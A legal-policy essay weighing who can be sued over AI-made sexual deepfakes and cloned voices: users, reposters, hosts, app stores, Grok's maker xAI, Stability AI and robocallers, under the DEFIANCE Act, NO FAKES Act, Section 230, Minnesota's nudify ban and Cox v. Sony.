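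*Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, an appeal to voters from the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, gives two reasons to pass the bill, that it would let victims seek justice and that it would curb harmful uses of AI. The first is easier to defend, because a victim who wins gets a finding that she was wronged and an order to delete the images, whether or not anyone else hears about her case. The second depends on deterrence, and the higher award adds little deterrence, since few individuals could pay even the lower one.

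Other parts of the bill could deter more than the damages would. If one stranger on a message board supplies a photograph and another makes the fake, both would be liable. The ten-year limit would help a girl who finds out at 16 that classmates made fakes of her, because she would have until she was 28 to sue. It would help much less against an anonymous maker, because the logs needed to identify that person may be gone if, for example, the internet provider deletes them after six months.

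When the maker used a hosted tool, the company that runs it usually has better records than the internet provider. xAI, which runs Grok and now calls itself SpaceXAI after merging with SpaceX, said in a July 2026 court filing that it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It credited those reports with at least 244 arrests, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). That is one arrest for every 214 suspended accounts. Arrests take time and one person can have several accounts, so the risk to each offender is probably higher. But these reports concern images of children, which the police pursue much harder than fakes of adults.

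A company's records help identify users only if the company hands them over. A woman in Wyoming alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from a photograph taken when she was about 11. She says xAI sent the center one report, left out the generated images and his IP address, and did not answer investigators' repeated requests for the address. Her law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says the center found 90 percent of xAI's reports unusable because they lacked user information. If these claims, which come only from her side, are true, a user of a hosted tool is much less likely to be identified than the company's records would suggest.

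In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man who it says used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as the first of its kind. xAI's terms of service make users cover its losses from their conduct, so it wants him to pay what his victims' lawsuits cost it. A company that sues its own customer doesn't need a John Doe subpoena to identify him, but it still can't collect more than he owns.

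### People who repost

A victim may find it easier to prove recklessness against someone who reposts a fake than against someone who reposts a leaked photograph. A person who passes on a real photograph can say he thought the woman had agreed to its release, but that excuse is weaker on a board where people post pictures of coworkers and ask strangers to digitally undress them. Under the DEFIANCE Act, a label marking the image as fake would not protect the reposter from liability.

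A reposter is no easier to find, though, because the victim needs a separate chain of subpoenas for each one. He could also argue that Section 230 protects users who forward other people's material, a question a judge left open in *Doe v. Williams*. I expect lawsuits to deter almost no reposting, except among people who know each other, such as students at one school.

### Hosts and app stores

Section 230 stops most suits against hosts over what their users post. It doesn't block intellectual property claims, which is why copyright notices work, or some sex-trafficking claims, which Congress exempted in 2018. Victims can't sue under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the government can act against a site directly. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous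 women*, 2026).

The NO FAKES Act would give victims more leverage over hosts. As introduced in 2025, the bill would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness, sexual or not, and let people sue over violations. Section 230 would not block these suits because the bill would classify the right as intellectual property. The bill would also cover products designed mainly to make unauthorized replicas of particular people, including many of the downloadable add-ons that reproduce one celebrity's face. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on June 18, 2026. Platforms would have to take down replicas that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

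Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that the bill does not target the real privacy harms of AI replicas and would add another layer of internet censorship. This objection is stronger against this bill than against the DEFIANCE Act. A sexual fake of a private person has almost no claim to protection, but a fake of a senator's voice may be satire, and a host that receives a complaint has little reason to find out whether it is.

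App stores are a newer target. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), a campaign director at the women's group UltraViolet cites an investigation that put the two companies' combined revenue from such apps at $3.9 billion. That figure greatly overstates what the stores earn from nudification because it includes Grok, which most people use for other things, but it does show that the companies could pay damages.

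It is doubtful that a court would make them pay. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over fake cryptocurrency apps in Google's store, ruling that Section 230 barred it, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs had argued that Google falsely advertised the store as safe. The judge let them revise their complaint.

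### Makers of undressing tools

A company whose only product digitally undresses people in photos can't argue that it didn't expect the misuse, but it can be hard to find. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. Most suits against individuals achieve less, but Indicator's 2025 audit still covered 85 such sites.

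In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind ClothOff, an app that a classmate had used to make fake nudes of her when she was 14. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and three months after she sued, her lawyers were still trying to serve it. The app's operators are hard to sue for roughly the same reasons as overseas robocallers.

Some states have therefore extended liability to firms that supply these tools or keep them running. California's Assembly Bill 621, adopted in 2025, lets victims sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps make sexual deepfakes. A firm that provides services to a deepfake site, such as hosting or payments, is presumed liable if it keeps serving the site for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does. Damages run from $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 for malice. The same approach worked on phone carriers.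 A payment company would likewise sooner drop a small customer than defend a lawsuit. I have found no report of a judgment in a victim's suit under the new provision.

Minnesota went further and banned the nudification tools themselves, effective August 1, 2026. The company behind an app or website faces a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access or download, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The law also lets the people depicted sue. xAI sued to block the law in July, calculating that a business whose users made 100,000 nudified images would owe $50 billion.

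The Justice Department sided with xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026), but on September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

The free-speech case against the ban is serious. In *nudification*, a collection of posts on the technology-policy blog Techdirt, Masnick and Moody (2026) point out that the law applies even when the person pictured consents, and that its list of intimate parts includes the inner thigh. So a woman who edits her own swimsuit photograph could expose the toolmaker to a $500,000 penalty. Legislators may have left consent out because software can't check it. But Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), though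 unsympathetic to Musk, calls the ban very badly drafted.

A penalty that size would probably make any national company block the feature in Minnesota. But a company with no American assets could ignore the penalty as easily as it ignores the teenager's complaint in New Jersey.

### Makers of general models

Grok also writes code and answers questions, and its owner, xAI, has a known address and a great deal of money. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court in California on January 23, accuses xAI of humiliating and sexually exploiting women by undressing them in images posted publicly on X. The woman who filed it had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that the complaint alleges xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not use standard methods to filter sexual and abusive content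 out of its training data.

Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March over images someone had made from their photographs. In July they added two more plaintiffs, including the woman in Wyoming. They accuse xAI of producing child sexual abuse material, benefiting from sex trafficking, negligence, defective design and creating a public nuisance, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). One of the federal statutes they rely on, Masha's Law, lets people sue over sexual exploitation they suffered as children. In another proposed class action, a survivor of childhood abuse alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of that abuse.

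The company denies responsibility in these cases and says that users generated the images, according to *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026). Who created the images matters because Section 230 protects a service only against claims over material from someone else. A company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the material loses the protection. The user supplies the idea through a short prompt and a photograph, but Grok generates the new picture. The Tennessee suit could test how far the law reaches, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026).

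One encouraging ruling for plaintiffs comes from a case about advertising on a social media platform. In *Bouck*, a judge let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) warns that the judge only assumed the allegations were true and that the decision doesn't bind other courts. I think the creator argument is strong for image generators, and stronger than for a host that only displays what someone uploads.

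When a company can appeal a Section 230 ruling may matter as much as how courts finally decide the question. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), a Ninth Circuit panel dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of a ruling that denied it Section 230 protection. A company that loses on this point in California must therefore usually go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal. The prospect of revealing its internal discussions of safeguards in discovery gives it a reason to settle that it wouldn't have if Section 230 ended the case at the start.

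### What the suits against xAI have produced

So far the rulings in these cases have been about procedure. Since November 2024, X's terms have directed users to sue in northern Texas, where critics say the company expects friendlier judges. In July a federal judge in New York refused to delay transferring a woman's suit to Texas, according to *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026). She had sued over nude pictures that Grok users made of her. The company has also sued Ashley St. Clair in Texas, arguing that she broke the terms by suing in New York, according to *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* (Law360).

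Plaintiffs have done better in San José. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that four people there resisted the Texas clause and kept their right to sue under pseudonyms. Three of them use X, and the company says they accepted the new terms by clicking a button marked "Got it". The fourth is not alleged to be an X user. In late September the judge declined to pause or move the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

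Like the fourth plaintiff, victims of deepfakes have often never used the tool, so they have no contract with its maker. Terms of service that require customers to sue in a distant court or arbitrate shouldn't bind a stranger whose photograph a customer uploaded.

The restrictions that cut Grok's output of sexual images in January came before the suits. The company had announced them by January 14, nine days before the first class action. It may have been reacting to regulators or anticipating lawsuits, and the suits now pending may keep it from loosening the restrictions.

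### Publishers of downloadable models

The July complaint also named Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, because the app used on the Tennessee teenagers' photographs allegedly relied on its models. Stability publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone can download a model, run it privately and remove its restrictions. When someone does this, Stability generally can't see their requests and has no account to suspend.

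The plaintiffs' case against Stability therefore concerns what it did before release. The company said in 2022 that it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and some users complained of censorship. That version was much less popular than the ones before and after it. Researchers found that a later version generated more sexual content. Annika Martin, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, says Stability knew how to prevent the abuse and chose profit instead. The company says safety is a top priority and that it has put robust safeguards in place.

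If Martin is right, liability could deter misuse, because a publisher that expects to pay for abuse has a reason to filter its model even if that makes it less popular. But this would affect only future releases, and people could keep using the old ones. Users can also teach a filtered model what the publisher left out. Many who do this are hobbyists, like the 2,804 uploaders of celebrity models, and they are as hard to find and as unlikely to pay as any other anonymous user.

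Causation is also harder to prove. When someone makes a picture with an app built on Stability's model, the company, the app's developer and the user all have a part in it, and each can blame another. In one Pennsylvania case, the plaintiffs did not know which tools to blame. More than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a private school over hundreds of fakes of at least 59 girls, and named "several unnamed" AI companies as defendants, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. They knew that male students had made the pictures, and they alleged that the school, which they could easily find, had failed to act.

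### *Cox v. Sony* and general-purpose services

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability, or legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed, in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were sharing music illegally, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company is contributorily liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A plaintiff can prove that intent by showing that the company induced the infringement or that its service is tailored to infringement. Continuing to serve customers the company knows are infringing is not enough to make it liable.

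The Supreme Court's decision governs only copyright. The Copyright Act has no rule on contributory infringement, so judges developed one, and the Court was free to narrow it. A legislature can write a different rule for another wrong, as California did when it made people liable for recklessly aiding a deepfake site. Where judges also make the law on AI harms, as with negligence, defendants will probably ask courts to apply the Supreme Court's reasoning.

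If courts did borrow the Cox rule, the result would depend on the product. The maker of an undressing app would stay liable because the app is tailored to the wrong. A plaintiff suing over a general chatbot would have to show inducement, and she might point to Musk's public enthusiasm for pictures of people in bikinis. A publisher of general-purpose model weights would be safest. The comparison with Cox is flawed, though, because Cox carried data between people who did the copying themselves, whereas Grok makes the picture. If xAI is a creator of the image, it is responsible for its own act, and the limits on secondary liability don't apply.

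Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but rejected the majority's narrow rule. She warned that the rule leaves internet providers with almost no reason to act against customers they know are infringing. In her view, this makes the safe harbor Congress wrote in 1998 nearly pointless, because firms accept its conditions to avoid liability.

Her warning matters for victims of intimate image abuse, who use copyright notices because hosts obey them. In the audit published in 2024, X removed every picture that researchers reported as infringing, but a host that ignored a notice then ran a greater risk than it does now. Copyright owners still have other claims against a host that stores the copies and profits from them, and large hosts will probably keep their takedown systems. A smaller host might now decide it can ignore the notices.

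### Cloned voices

People who receive phone calls that use deepfaked voices without their consent can already sue the caller. On February 8, 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA, so a caller who uses one without consent owes the recipient the same damages as for a prerecorded call. Judges may disagree with the agency's reading, but it fits the words of the statute, and a prerecorded message in a cloned voice would be illegal even without the ruling.

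Eighteen days earlier, thousands of New Hampshire voters had received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to skip the primary and save their vote for the November election. In March, the League of Women Voters and several voters sued Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had commissioned the calls, and companies that helped send them. They sued under the TCPA and the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating voters.

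Kramer was easier to find than most anonymous callers. State investigators and the telephone industry traced the calls to a Texas company within about two weeks, and the man who had made the recording for $150 then told reporters that Kramer had paid him. Even so, Kramer said he would not pay the FCC's $6 million fine, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in 2025. Lingo Telecom, the carrier, did pay its $1 million penalty.

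The plaintiffs did not sue the company whose software had cloned the voice. The TCPA applies to whoever makes the call, and the ruling did not extend it to toolmakers. The TCPA also does not apply to cloned voices in online videos or an app's voice messages, but the NO FAKES Act would. A class action against an established company that uses cloned voices to sell insurance could be worth millions, so I expect the ruling, like the statute before it, to deter such companies well and overseas scammers hardly at all.

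### Should the developer pay?

The case for suing developers starts from the weaknesses of suits against users. A company such as xAI can be found, can pay damages, and can change its tool for everyone at once. It can also learn from a judgment against it, because its lawyers will certainly hear of it. If a victim wins $150,000 from one user, the other users may never hear of it.

Even a small chance of an award for each image is enough to concern a large company. Researchers estimated that Grok's account posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. If one in a thousand led to a $150,000 award, the company would owe $270 million. By contrast, based on the earlier example, a user whose victim has a one-in-twenty chance of finding the image faces an expected loss of about $9.

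Developers also know what the safeguard would be. When NPR reporters typed "put her in a bikini" into several chatbots, Google's and OpenAI's refused. If competitors already refuse a request, a court in an ordinary negligence case can ask why this company didn't. Negligence has another advantage over a flat penalty such as Minnesota's, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing and so has less reason to ban everything that might cause trouble.

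Opponents worry that filters will block lawful uses, and a filter can block more lawful requests than abusive ones. Suppose people ask a tool for a million picture edits a day, of which 10,000 are abusive, and a filter catches 99 percent of the abusive requests but also blocks 2 percent of the others. It would stop 9,900 abusive edits and refuse 19,800 legitimate ones, including swimwear advertisements, medical illustrations and political cartoons. I think refusing that many legitimate edits is justified to stop people from undressing photographs of real people, because a refused customer can use ordinary editing software but a victim can't undo the picture. It would be much harder to justify for a filter on political satire.

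The strongest objection is that suits can make hosted tools safer while determined users move to models they run themselves, as some file sharers moved to networks that the record companies weren't watching. Cui and colleagues' detection software attributed more than half of the fakes on one message board to downloadable models. But the Wyoming plaintiff's lawyer says police told her the stepfather chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other AI models. He cared about convenience, and so do many casual users. Each extra step should discourage some of them, even if the most committed continue.

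That same account shows the problem with causation. If he would otherwise have used another tool, Grok's lax safeguards may have made no difference to his stepdaughter, and a court may doubt that the company caused her injury. For deterrence, a safeguard that stops a third of would-be offenders is worth having even if nobody can say which third, but a tort plaintiff normally has to show that it would have stopped the person who harmed her. This is a good reason for a statute that sets a fixed sum for failing to use a standard safeguard, so that each victim doesn't have to prove what would have happened.

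These arguments favor suits against companies that run the tool and can see the request. They are weaker for suits against publishers of model weights, who make their main choice before release. I would limit those publishers' liability to what they knew and could have filtered at release, partly because a broader rule would burden universities and small developers as well as careless companies.

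### Other harms done with AI

As with sexual deepfakes, many separate people can cheaply commit fraud with cloned voices, and they hide behind false numbers and accounts and seldom have assets an American court can reach. Fraud victims at least know they have been robbed, whereas many people never see the deepfakes made of them. But by the time fraud victims find out, the money is usually gone, and the caller is often abroad.

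Suing the toolmaker is less promising for fraud, because the request usually looks innocent. A system can recognize a request to undress a woman in a photograph, but a request for a polite email about an overdue invoice looks the same whether it comes from an accountant or a swindler. A voice-cloning company can do somewhat better by requiring proof that the speaker agreed, so suing over a missing consent check makes more sense than suing over a phishing email. Carriers, banks and payment apps see the patterns that reveal a fraud, so they are better placed to stop it.

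Fake reviews and mass-produced spam follow the same pattern as fraud. A suit over harassment by someone the victim knows is closer to the ordinary intimate-image suit, in which the victim has a suspect and mostly needs proof. Schoolchildren who make fakes of classmates are easy to identify but have no money, so their parents and schools may be the only defendants who can pay.

These difficulties don't arise when the defendant is a known business with assets, such as a landlord who screens tenants with a biased program, a company whose chatbot misleads its customers, or a developer that trains on pirated work. One example is Strike 3's $359 million claim against Meta over Strike 3's films. The outcome will depend on whether Strike 3 can prove who downloaded them.
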